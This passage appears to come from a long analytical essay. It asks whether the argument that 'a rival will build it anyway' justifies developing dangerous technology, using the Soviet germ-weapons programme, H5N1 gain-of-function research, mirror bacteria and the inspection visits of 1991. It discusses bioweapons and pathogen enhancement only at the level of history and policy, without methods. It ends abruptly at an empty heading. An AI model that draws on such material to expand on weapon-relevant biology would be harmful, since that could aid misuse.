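Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious chemist in his thirties, did a great deal to revive the Soviet biological weapons program. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had used his influence with Stalin and Khrushchev to suppress genetics until 1964, and Soviet biology was still far behind the West. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He became one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and he reportedly impressed Brezhnev.

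Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected from the programme in 1989, said that Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 to argue that the country needed germ weapons based on the new biology. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum. Friends in the Academy of Sciences had told him about it, and said that Ovchinnikov had modelled it on a physicist's 1938 letter urging Stalin to acquire nuclear weapons.

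Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Central Committee would ignore a proposal for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal, but several scientists said in interviews that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in germ weapons and saw them as a way to gain political power and distribute research money.

Ovchinnikov's main ally in the military was General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor who had been involved with germ weapons since before the Second World War and had directed the programme since the 1950s. Smirnov believed in the weapons, and his directorate would have had little future without them. Their aims were compatible because Ovchinnikov could offer a new technology and Smirnov could explain to other generals why they needed it.

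Their success only partly fits Evangelista's finding that new Soviet weapons came from the top, in response to developments abroad. Here a scientist and a general promoted the idea from below, as Americans often did. But they apparently still had to present it as a response to the United States, so the supposed American programme was useful to them whether or not they believed it existed.

### Who needed to believe it

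In his 2014 testimony, Leitenberg called the American deception "incomprehensibly foolish" but concluded that it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former members of the Politburo's staff, foreign ministry officials and senior managers from the programme. He also noted that the deception never comes up in a set of Central Committee papers that researchers obtained in 2006.

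This is compatible with what he and Zilinskas had written about anthrax two years earlier. The deception could have led officials to make more of one weapon without affecting the decision to break the treaty. A false report about what the Americans were testing seems more likely to change a production plan than to decide national policy.

The Central Committee papers are weak evidence about 1971, because they date from 1986 to 1992. By then senior officials were discussing how to conceal the programme and had little reason to explain why Brezhnev had expanded it fifteen or twenty years before. The National Security Archive, which published some of the papers, names the foreign minister, the defence minister and the Politburo member in charge of military industry among those involved. Soviet officials who had believed the false reports would also not have called them a deception, so it is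 more useful to look for any mention of a secret American programme.

The papers from 1969 to 1971 that could settle the matter are still closed. Interviews are a poor substitute because even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership reached such decisions.

Later events give some indirect support to Leitenberg's view. Soviet intelligence found no secret American programme between 1971 and 1992, yet the Soviet one continued. Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied its existence to American and British leaders. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, the military officials in charge still advised President Yeltsin to continue the programme. The officials' interest in their own institutes explains this persistence better than fear of an American programme that nobody could find, though some of them may also have sincerely believed that America was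 cheating.

Zilinskas lists six factors behind the original decision:

1. The existing programme gave supporters of germ weapons an institutional base.
2. The civilian biotechnology industry provided a cover.
3. Influential scientists told the leadership that it needed the new biology for weapons, and that the Americans were already working on them.
4. The military was inclined to acquire any new technology that appeared in the West, and had plenty of money.
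5. The General Staff thought such weapons might be decisive in a war with the United States or China.
6. The programme could probably remain secret.

Only the third of the six reasons involves the alleged American germ-weapons programme. The second and sixth explain why the project was feasible, and the other three would have applied even if everyone in Moscow had believed Nixon. The expansion therefore probably did not depend on the belief that America was cheating.

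The belief could still have helped to overcome opposition. Some officers in the defence ministry already thought germ weapons useless, and Nixon's decision to give them up probably strengthened their case. In Zilinskas's reconstruction, Smirnov replied that the Americans were lying and had only moved their work elsewhere. Military intelligence would have helped him, since it routinely exaggerated American capabilities to win money for new weapons. Smirnov could have used the claim as a convenient excuse, while a general who had trusted his reports could have sincerely acted on it.

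This reconstruction fits the interviews, but much of it is conjecture about what Smirnov would have said. He may have believed every word. After decades in a secret programme, he may have found it hard to imagine that another country would simply close its own.

The Soviet justification is also hard to accept because a programme meant to deter an American attack should have been visible enough for the Americans to fear it, and able to reach them. The Soviet programme was secret and could not reach most of the United States. It makes more sense as preparation for a surprise attack, or for a war in Europe or with China. Wellerstein also considers whether it was simply "bureaucracy run amok", but doubts that this is a sufficient explanation.

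### The view from Moscow and the view from Washington

The builders in Moscow claimed that their rival would have the weapon whatever they did. The United States did have a programme before November 1969. After that, the claim failed on existence, apart from the CIA's small stock, so the question of timing did not arise. It also failed unusually clearly on independence, because the United States had given up its weapons without asking for anything in return. Thousands of scientists still heard for years that they were in a race with the United States. Biopreparat is therefore one of the best examples for people who think that feared rivals are often imaginary.

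From Washington, the same events look like a warning against restraint. The Soviet programme expanded after the American one had closed, which is almost exactly the pattern Harold Brown described for Soviet forces in general. Trachtenberg's objection to the idea that American restraint produces Soviet restraint is also much stronger for germ weapons than for missiles, because the United States was not adding other kinds of germ weapons at the same time.

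Brezhnev's reported remarks to the Politburo in 1971 support this reading. He said the Soviet Union would go along with the capitalists for a while, because it needed their credit and technology, but would "continue massive military programs" and return to a more aggressive policy by the mid-1980s. He was defending better relations with the United States against critics in his own party, so he may have been telling them what they wanted to hear. But a secret germ-weapons programme would have suited the policy he described.

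Both readings can be correct because they concern different countries. Soviet officials were wrong to believe that the United States would go ahead with biological weapons even if the Soviet Union held back, but an American who believed the same about the Soviet Union in 1969 would have been right.

Nixon's decision was still an imperfect test of one-sided restraint. His science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had urged him to publicise any renunciation widely because earlier American policy had created a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". Meanwhile, the FBI and the Army were adding to that skepticism in Moscow, where Soviet leaders received secret reports that Nixon's public promise was false. Their response shows how they treated restraint they had some reason to doubt, but it is weaker evidence of how they would have treated restraint they believed in.

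The Americans also could not see how the Soviets reacted. Warnke's proposed experiment with restraint concerned forces that satellites could count, but germ-weapons work can be done in an ordinary-looking laboratory. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on the Soviet programme in the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value", so Washington could not have adjusted its policy in response even if it had planned to.

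The evidence does not show that American restraint caused the Soviet expansion. Soviet planners may have liked the idea of a weapon their enemies lacked, as Wohlstetter's opportunistic rival would. But the 1967 decree had already called for more Soviet work in response to a real American programme. If Nixon had kept that programme, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov could have made the same argument with better evidence.

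The earlier American programme also made it easier for the Soviets to build biological weapons, as had happened with the atomic bomb. Leitenberg finds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in American work before 1969. The Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its weapons, which Soviet engineers apparently copied.

The Americans also gave up little that they valued. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had sent the White House studies arguing that germ weapons were risky and of limited use. The administration also wanted to answer public criticism, which the Vietnam War had made worse. A stockpile of germ weapons would not have protected anyone from a Soviet germ attack. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it continued research on vaccines and other defences.

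The main drawback of stopping was probably that Washington gave less attention to the danger. American and European defences against disease were poor, and the Soviet programme went on for almost two decades before Pasechnik's defection gave Western governments a detailed inside account. If war had broken out in Europe in that time, NATO's forces could have faced weapons that their governments hardly knew about. More spending on intelligence and medical defences would have reduced that danger without a new American germ-weapons programme.

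## Gain-of-function research and the argument that others will do it

In 2011 two groups of flu researchers altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one group, in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people, and the researchers wanted to find out whether that could change. Critics feared that the new viruses might escape, or that somebody would copy them.

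Neither group was building a weapon, but people who defend such experiments also argue that the danger will arrive whether or not researchers create it. The "rival" in their argument may be nature, a laboratory abroad, a hostile state or a terrorist. These behave so differently that, for each one, we need to ask separately whether the rival exists, when it would produce the danger, and whether it would do so independently of the research.

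### When the rival is nature

Kawaoka made the nature version of the argument at a press conference in January 2013. He said the viruses in the ferret studies were only a few mutations away from ordinary bird flu. Some of those mutations were already circulating in wild strains, "so that risk already exists in nature", as Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* quotes him. Fouchier added that knowing which mutations mattered should improve surveillance.

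He was right that the threat existed, since H5N1 was already infecting birds and occasionally people. The timing of any pandemic was unknown and still is. In the ten years after he spoke, the virus infected many more kinds of mammal but did not start a human pandemic. Nature fits the inevitability premise better than any government could, because how fast a virus mutates is independent of what laboratories decide.

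It doesn't follow that anyone should make the virus first. A country that lacks a dangerous virus is no worse off for lacking it when the natural one appears. The experiments help only if the knowledge leads to better vaccines or earlier warning. Let *p* be the probability that nature produces such a pandemic, *r* the share of the harm that the research would prevent, and *a* the probability that the research itself starts one. If the two pandemics would be equally bad, the research reduces the expected harm only when

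*p* × *r* > *a*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is one in ten and *r* is one in twenty. The chance of an accident then has to be below one in 200. The claim that nature will do it anyway is about *p*, but most of the dispute over gain-of-function research is about *r* and *a*. The natural virus might also evolve by a different route from the one taken in the laboratory, which would make *r* smaller.

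### The voluntary pause of 2012–13

Laboratories can agree to stop experiments. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. The pause also covered work with the live viruses that had already spread between ferrets, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). The announcement, *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012), had 39 signatories, who worked in the United States, Canada, Japan, mainland China, Hong Kong and several European countries. One of them was Hualan Chen, who ran a leading bird flu laboratory in Harbin.

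Conscience was one motive for the pause, but CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that Fouchier also acknowledged worrying that governments might step in and stop the research. He said, "It's a pity that it has come to this."

The pause, planned for 60 days, lasted a year. The researchers ended it in January 2013 because its aims had "been met in some countries" and nearly met in others (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*). Laboratories that relied on American funding had to wait a little longer, until the US government finished its new rules.

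In May 2013 Chen's group published a study in which hybrids of H5N1 and a human flu virus spread between guinea pigs. So a laboratory in China could do comparable work, and it published results within months of the pause. The publication date does not show that Chen broke the agreement, because her group could have finished the study before January 2012.

The pause is decent evidence against the claim that other laboratories will carry on even if some stop. The leading groups in several countries stopped together without a treaty. But they formed a small community whose members knew one another, and they all expected to resume, so nobody had to give up a discovery permanently. A laboratory outside the group could have continued in secret, and even one working openly might not have published within the year, because results often take longer than that to appear in a journal.

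### The American funding pause of 2014–17

In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes in its own laboratories, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked researchers who already had money for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause first affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later allowed ten of them to continue. In December 2017, case-by-case review replaced the pause.

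This was a test of one-sided restraint, because other governments did not stop their own funding. The test was muddled, though, because American agencies were paying for some of the leading work abroad. In the best-known case, Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands did not simply carry on after the United States held back, because some of its flu experiments depended on American grants and stopped when the money did. It became public only in early 2019 that he and Kawaoka had permission to resume.

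The evidence from China is harder to interpret. In 2017 scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology published experiments with hybrid bat coronaviruses, which some critics count as gain-of-function research. NIH had helped pay for the work and had decided in 2016 that the grant fell outside the pause. A foreign laboratory was therefore doing something close to what the Americans had suspended, but partly with American money, so the experiments are weak evidence of what China would have done alone.

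Better evidence would be a list of the relevant experiments from those years, with their starting dates and funding sources. If foreign funders had taken up projects the Americans dropped, the claim that others will do it would be much stronger. A count of publications could not settle the question, because scientists disagree about which experiments to include and some foreign work would have gone ahead anyway.

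Rival foreign laboratories did exist, then, and the timing also supports the claim, since several groups were within months or a few years of one another. The claim is weakest on independence. These laboratories shared funders, journals and reputations, so they could influence one another in ways that Stalin's weapons designers and the Americans could not. We cannot infer anything from the pauses about a military laboratory that has its own budget and does not publish.

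### Building a threat in order to study it

Military biologists have a stronger reason to think about hostile states. In the 1980s the US Army wanted a large chamber for testing germs in the air, and a senator asked whether it could be used to develop weapons. Defence secretary Caspar Weinberger replied that the purpose was defensive, but that to be sure the protective systems worked, "we must challenge them with known or suspected Soviet agents." *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* quotes this exchange and also describes three secret projects that *The New York Times* revealed on 4 September 2001:

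- *Clear Vision.* The CIA had a Soviet germ bomblet rebuilt and tested how it spread its contents, reportedly using a harmless substitute.
- *Jefferson.* The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Soviet scientists had modified, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.
- *Bacus.* A Pentagon agency bought ordinary equipment and set up a small production site, to see whether anybody would notice. It made only a harmless substitute.

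The National Security Council official responsible for germ weapons had not known about two of the three projects. The United States had also left them out of the annual declarations that members of the Biological Weapons Convention make to reassure one another. Officials approved Clear Vision over the objections of a State Department lawyer. The army's medical laboratory had earlier decided against repeating the Soviet anthrax work because it might violate the treaty.

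Of the three projects, Jefferson had the best factual basis. The Soviet strain was real, and Russia had promised in 2000 to share a sample but never did. If it had, the Americans would not have needed to make their own. The first two copied weapons that an enemy had developed, which is a much firmer starting point than a guess about what an enemy might invent.

An outsider would have struggled to distinguish these projects from a weapons programme. In 1969, when the United States still had one, a Pentagon official found it hard to say how much of the research was offensive, because much of it served offence and defence equally. A former director of the army's medical laboratory later offered Congress a test. Early research looks the same in both cases, he said, but a vaccine maker then tries to weaken the microbe, while a weapons maker tries to make it more harmful, produce it in bulk and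 spread it. By that test, some American defensive work after 2001 counted as weapons work. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in 1988 had resorted to distinguishing the two by the researcher's intention, which an inspector cannot observe.

Outsiders' suspicions can also be wrong. In 2001 a German campaign group accused a military laboratory of doing offensive work because its bacteria carried antibiotic-resistance genes. The strain had come from a Swedish laboratory with those genes already in it, as an ordinary research tool.

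Chinese officials seem to have believed that the United States still had an offensive programme, and one remarked in April 2001 that "Defensive BW research can easily be offensive." After the newspaper report, a European official worried that other countries would find it easier to pass off questionable projects as biodefence. American threat research could therefore encourage the foreign programmes it was meant to guard against. Publishing the purpose and scale of each project would have reduced that risk, but it might also have shown an enemy where the vaccine was weak.

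For hostile states, the answers vary. The Soviet Union meets the tests of existence and timing, and largely that of independence, since it expanded its programme after the United States had closed its own. The evidence since then is much thinner. By the early 2000s American officials said that thirteen countries had offensive programmes, but they did not publish their evidence. In 2002 John Bolton, an under secretary of state, accused Cuba of at least a limited offensive research effort. Two years later he repeated the charge while conceding that the intelligence was "problematic". Without evidence of a specific strain, such as the sample or defector's account that researchers can cite for a Soviet one, a government can justify almost any experiment as defence against thirteen suspects.

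Bacus mainly addressed the last version of the claim, that terrorists or other small groups could secretly make germ weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried to use anthrax in the early 1990s and failed. Weeks after the newspaper report, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a panel of outside scientists later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove the case.

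On existence, the claim that terrorists will do it anyway is therefore true of ordinary germs. On timing, no terrorist group is known to have come close to having an enhanced pathogen. On independence, a government laboratory's restraint is unlikely to make a terrorist give up, but it could limit what he can do, because he may depend heavily on the laboratory's published methods, its trained staff or, if the FBI was right, its anthrax.

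### The rules since 2025

American rules on such work changed repeatedly after the ferret studies.

| Date | American rule |
|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Two policies on research that could be misused, first for funding agencies and then for institutions |
| October 2014 | Funding pause |
| 2017 | Case-by-case review of work on potential pandemic pathogens |
| 2024 | A single policy to replace these, due to take effect on 6 May 2025 |
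| 5 May 2025 | An executive order halts the new policy and calls for a stricter one |
| 20 July 2026 | The stricter policy appears |

President Trump's order came one day before the 2024 policy was due to start. It told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and to suspend it at home until new rules were ready. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the White House had 120 days to write the rules. It missed that deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

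The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for experiments likely to make a microbe more harmful or transmissible, or to produce one of several similar outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. Borderline projects go to a single review board. Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls under the rules, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that say it does not. Violators can lose federal research money for up to five years.

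Officials also rejected the argument that foreign laboratories would do the work anyway, at least for the riskiest research. The policy opens by saying that biological research keeps the United States a global leader. That claim is often used to argue that America must not fall behind, but the policy still bans some research on the grounds that it "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance."

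The ban still has large gaps. It mostly exempts purely computational work, and it covers only federally funded work. Its drafters concede that stopping everyone else in the United States would take new legislation. An American scientist who says that others will do it could therefore be referring to a private American company.

Scientists disagree about whether the ban is wise. The American Society for Microbiology said it would impede the country's ability to deal with infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules thought the wording too vague. The vagueness is partly deliberate, because the drafters replaced a list of named microbes with a judgement about risk. Agencies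 had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review panels. The suspension Trump ordered in 2025 stays in force until each agency has its guidance and reviewers in place.

When Trump signed the order, neither China nor the European Union had a comparable ban. China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 sorts biotechnology research by risk and requires approval or registration for the riskier kinds. European rules deal mainly with laboratory safety and exports. In 2012, the Dutch government used export rules to make Fouchier apply for a licence before publishing his ferret study.

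The American ban is another test of one-sided restraint, and a clearer one than the funding pause because it also withdraws American money from laboratories in countries of concern. If Chinese or European institutions take up the abandoned projects in the next few years, that will support the inevitability premise. The disadvantage is that the United States can no longer attach conditions to the work of foreign laboratories it has stopped funding.

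### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed building blocks for proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and most experts think it would take ten to thirty years.

Several of the scientists best placed to build mirror bacteria have argued that nobody should. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria and that natural predators might be unable to consume them. The bacteria could then spread through many ecosystems and kill people, animals and plants. The 38 authors worked in several countries, including China and the United States, and most had at first been sceptical of the risks. Asimov Press' *The Dangers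 of Mirrored Life* reports that some had shared a $3 million American grant in 2019 to design and build mirror cells.

Scientists who warned against making mirror bacteria rejected the argument that somebody will build them eventually, so responsible scientists should do it first and develop defences. They said that researchers can study mirror molecules and the immune system without making a living mirror organism, and that no defence could protect whole ecosystems once the bacteria were loose. They also thought that making even a deliberately weakened version would help others make a dangerous one, because removing the safeguards would be fairly easy.

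In both of Jervis's games, a state that holds back while its rival arms gets the worst result, so fear of the rival is a reason to build. With mirror bacteria, however, a country that builds its own after a rival has done so gains no protection and only adds a second source of disaster. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, therefore advise the United States to commit to not developing mirror life, "even if other actors are suspected of pursuing it." They also advise working with China from the start, since an effort confined to allies might provoke a competition. This reasoning depends on everyone accepting how dangerous the bacteria would be. A government that believed it could control them as a weapon would weigh the outcomes differently, and Kalra and colleagues list that belief among the possible motives for building them.

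So far the restraint seems to have held. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported in July 2026 that no group was known to be trying to create mirror life, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror-life projects. The new American policy counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. ECOticias reports that a UNESCO committee has recommended a global moratorium and that two private funders have refused to pay for such work.

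As far as anyone can tell, nobody is currently building mirror bacteria, and the danger is at least a decade away. The claim that others would build them regardless also looks weak. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the scientists' technical report predicted that ordinary scientific progress would probably lead to mirror life if nobody raised serious concerns, and several of the most likely builders changed course once they had heard those concerns. But they gave up little by stopping, because success was years away and mirror molecules for medicine can be made by other means. The warning would not deter an extremist who wanted to do as much harm as possible.

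The harder disagreement is about where to stop, and the main published dissent is Zhu (2025), *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in Hangzhou, wants people to distinguish research on mirror molecules from the distant prospect of mirror organisms. Adamala and colleagues also want most work on mirror molecules to continue, but they would block a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Zhu has been working towards a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that makes a cell's proteins, and believes it could speed up useful research. Some scientists already think nobody should build one, according to the WHO (2026).

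## What verification would have changed

Most of the builders in these cases never saw inside a rival's laboratory and relied on rumours, journals, parades and photographs. Governments arranged visits in a few cases, with mixed success in ending the scares, partly because a visitor who found nothing still had to judge how far that ruled out a weapons programme.

### Proving that there is no factory

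This example uses invented numbers. A government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival has a crash programme, which would need a large plant. If the plant exists, a search has a 10 percent chance of missing it. If it doesn't exist, the search has a 5 percent chance of reporting one anyway, because analysts occasionally mistake a fertiliser works for a weapons plant. The search reports no plant.

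| | Programme exists | No programme |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the search | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the search reports no plant | 10% | 95% |
| The two multiplied | 5% | 47.5% |

The probability that the programme exists is now 5 ÷ (5 + 47.5), or about 9.5 percent.

The drop from 50 to 9.5 percent is large, but the government may still build. Under the simple rule that building is worth it when *p* × *L* > *C*, a government at 50 percent should build if the loss it fears is more than twice the cost. At 9.5 percent, the loss has to be more than about 10.5 times the cost. The search therefore changes the decision only for a government whose ratio of loss to cost lies between those two figures. People who fear total defeat may put the ratio at a hundred, and they would build with or without the search.

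A second search with the same odds would lower the probability to about 1 percent, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. They would not be independent if both searches relied on satellites and the plant was hidden under a mountain.

How much verification could have changed depends heavily on how hard the weapon is to hide. If a search for a germ-weapons laboratory would miss it 80 percent of the time, finding nothing would lower the probability that it exists only from 50 to 44 percent. This is why Corona's satellite photographs could largely settle the missile gap, while nothing comparable existed for germ weapons. Even a perfect search shows only what the rival has today, and the *p* in the rule also has to cover a programme that the rival might start next year.

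### The inspections that the treaty left out

Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included on-site checks and a ban on research. Leitenberg reports that the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both when they negotiated the final text.

Inspectors with free access would probably have caught the Soviet programme once its factories were running. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command from 1988, later defected to the United States. His memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), describes the large fermenters at two of the plants as "unmistakable evidence" of weapons work. Smaller laboratories would have been harder to judge, since the same equipment makes vaccines. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma, because states want to limit a military technology while keeping its civilian uses.

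The Soviet Union would probably have refused to sign a treaty with real inspections. At first it opposed Britain's proposal altogether. Washington would have learned little from a refusal, since Moscow was keeping inspectors away from its nuclear weapons too.

### The visits of 1991

After Vladimir Pasechnik's defection in 1989, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's suspected sites. About fifteen American and British experts arrived in Moscow in January 1991. The Soviet hosts chose what to show them. The defence ministry refused to open anything, so Biopreparat offered four of its roughly forty sites.

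Alibek, who escorted the visitors, describes repeated efforts to delay them. The bus driver had instructions not to hurry, and the first institute's director talked for most of the morning and then served a huge lunch. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the director warned that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend two weeks in quarantine, although Alibek had already ordered the place disinfected. Chris Davis, who led the British group, reached a dark room where the light bulb had supposedly burnt out. When he took out a flashlight, his guide tried to grab it.

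When Davis finally lit the room, he saw that explosions had pitted the walls. The guide blamed workmen's hammers, forgetting that he was supposed to say the explosions helped to test defences against germ aerosols. That story would have been much harder to refute. A few years later, American officials could have given nearly the same explanation for Clear Vision, the CIA's reconstruction of a Soviet bomblet.

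Davis told Alibek over dinner that the visitors did not believe a word. They had Pasechnik's account, so they expected lies and knew roughly where to look. But their disbelief did not end the programme. Internal Soviet documents described in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that officials had decided to keep concealing it even after Pasechnik defected.

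The Soviet visit to America that December is the nearest these cases come to a direct test of whether inspecting sites changes minds. Thirteen Soviet scientists, officers, diplomats and intelligence men toured four sites they had asked to see. Before they left Moscow, an intelligence officer had shown them satellite photographs of a suspicious round building at Fort Detrick, the former centre of American germ-weapons research.

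The building contained road salt, which one colonel tasted to confirm what it was. Another member of the military group climbed on a laboratory bench and started pulling tiles from the ceiling. A third stopped the bus in Arkansas and climbed a water tower.

Alibek was suspicious at first too. He had coached his own technicians to deceive visitors, so when the Americans answered easily, he wondered whether somebody had coached them. The layout of the laboratory at Dugway, a test site in Utah, reminded him of a Soviet weapons plant. He changed his mind mostly because of signs of disuse. The door fittings at Dugway had rusted. At Pine Bluff, the old germ-weapons factory in Arkansas, dust covered the floor of the building that had once treated contaminated waste, and he picked up a notebook with entries from 1973. Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, compared with two thousand in the Soviet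 programme.

The signs of eighteen years of neglect were better evidence than anything his hosts told him, because it is harder to fake that much neglect than to coach a technician. By the end of the Arkansas visit, he was convinced that the Americans had stopped.

The officers on the same bus were not convinced. The colonel who led them called the trip "just eyewash". In the terms of the worked example, they thought that if there was a programme, the chance of seeing nothing was close to 100 percent. Anyone who assumes that will learn nothing from a visit of any length.

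The delegation wrote a ten-page report. Alibek says that General Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, and one of the delegates then attached a "summary" claiming the trip had proved that an American weapons programme existed. It went to the Kremlin with an army recommendation to continue offensive research. Kalinin had not been on the trip, but he had an interest in protecting his agency. Before the group left, he had reportedly told the same delegate to come back with evidence of American weapons, whatever he saw.

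It is unclear whether the summary persuaded anybody. President Yeltsin banned offensive research in April 1992, four months after the visit.

### How far to trust Alibek

Most of the detail about both visits comes from Alibek, who is not always reliable. The Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* reports that American officials still valued his account of the Soviet programme. Philip Russell, a retired army general and physician, thought Alibek had solid first-hand knowledge of Soviet anthrax but was "more fanciful than precise" on some other subjects, such as his claim about putting Ebola genes into smallpox. In March 2003 Alibek said he had no doubt that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He also had a financial reason to make the threats he described sound worse, because he was developing products against them and, by his own count, had won about $28 million in federal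 money for himself or the organisations that employed him.

He is fairly reliable about what he ran or saw, but much less so about what he heard or worked out for himself. As a medical student, he concluded that the Soviets had used tularemia, a bacterial disease, against the Germans at Stalingrad. Outside experts dispute this, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

Alibek describes a meeting in 1988 at which he calculated how long it would take to produce enough anthrax for the ten warheads of an SS-18, a missile that could reach American cities. He also says that the Soviets had adapted single-warhead intercontinental missiles for germs by the 1970s. Leitenberg found no evidence that any germ warhead for these missiles existed. The meeting could still have happened, since officers can plan to fill warheads that nobody has built yet, but Alibek was less well placed to know about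 the 1970s, when he was a junior officer far from headquarters.

His conclusion about the American sites is probably right, because he saw them himself and Soviet intelligence never found a secret American programme. It was also convenient for him, since he would soon be living in America. There is more reason to be cautious about the story of the summary, because he had been quarrelling with Kalinin for two years and NTI confirms only that the Soviet side accused the Americans of continuing offensive work.

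### The agreement of 1992

Russia went further in September 1992, when it agreed in a joint statement with the United States and Britain, usually called the Trilateral Agreement, to open its defence ministry's germ-weapons sites. The three governments never agreed on how visits to military sites would work, and the process ended in 1996. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators, who "ran these negotiations into the ground", and a president who had lost interest. NTI also points to competing diplomatic business, and says that many of the officers who had run the Soviet programme gained control of the commission meant to oversee its dismantling. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

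Western funding gave outsiders access to more sites than the agreement did. Western governments offered to pay for converting civilian institutes to peaceful work, and more than forty former Soviet sites have joined projects with the United States since 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* reports that the Americans involved found the weapons complex had been larger than most analysts realised. Leitenberg thinks these visits gave real assurance about the civilian institutes. The defence ministry supported the military laboratories, which presumably needed foreign money less.

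American secrecy was an obstacle too. In 2001 the United States rejected both a draft protocol to strengthen the germ-weapons treaty and the negotiations that had produced it (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002, *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*). Inspectors might have found Clear Vision and the other secret biodefence projects, which became public that same year.

### A laser in Kazakhstan

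In 1977 George Keegan, who had just retired as head of US Air Force intelligence, said the Soviets were developing a particle-beam weapon near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. They were actually testing nuclear rocket engines there. In the 1980s *Soviet Military Power*, the Pentagon's illustrated annual on Soviet forces, warned that lasers at Sary Shagan, also in Kazakhstan, could attack satellites. Such warnings helped justify President Reagan's plan for a missile defence in space.

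In July 1989 Soviet scientists took a group of American congressmen, physicists and journalists to Sary Shagan. The lasers they saw were far too weak to be weapons. The suspicion that the site had a laser weapon had some basis, because Soviet engineers had tried for years to build one there that could destroy incoming warheads, and had given up.

A short visit could settle the matter because a laser's size is difficult to hide from a physicist standing beside it. But it did so for only one site, and anyone who wanted to go on believing could suppose the real weapon was somewhere else. The visit also came six years after Reagan announced the American programme.

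### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil went much further than a single visit. Both had military governments for much of the 1970s and early 1980s, and both worked on enriching uranium at plants closed to international inspectors. Each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. Argentina announced in 1983 that it had learned to enrich uranium, and Brazil announced the same in 1987.

By then both countries had civilian presidents, who began to visit each other's formerly secret plants. In 1991 the two countries created a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, also checks both countries, neither of which has built a bomb.

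The two presidents had decided to cooperate some years before the agency existed, so the inspections probably did not cause this restraint. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that, in general, both sides have to be open to a deal before asking how to enforce one is worthwhile. But the inspectors made the decision easier to keep, since a suspicious general in either country could now read his own countrymen's reports on the neighbour.

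According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), political change at home, such as new leadership, can make arms control possible. The return of civilian rule in both countries seems to fit this pattern. Good relations are not strictly necessary, though, since states have also managed arms control in tense times, according to War on the Rocks.

The claim that the rival would build a bomb anyway appears to have been false of both countries. Each had an enrichment programme, and each accepted limits when the other did. But they also had other reasons for their programmes, including prestige, and perhaps neither ever firmly decided to build a weapon.

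### Iraq

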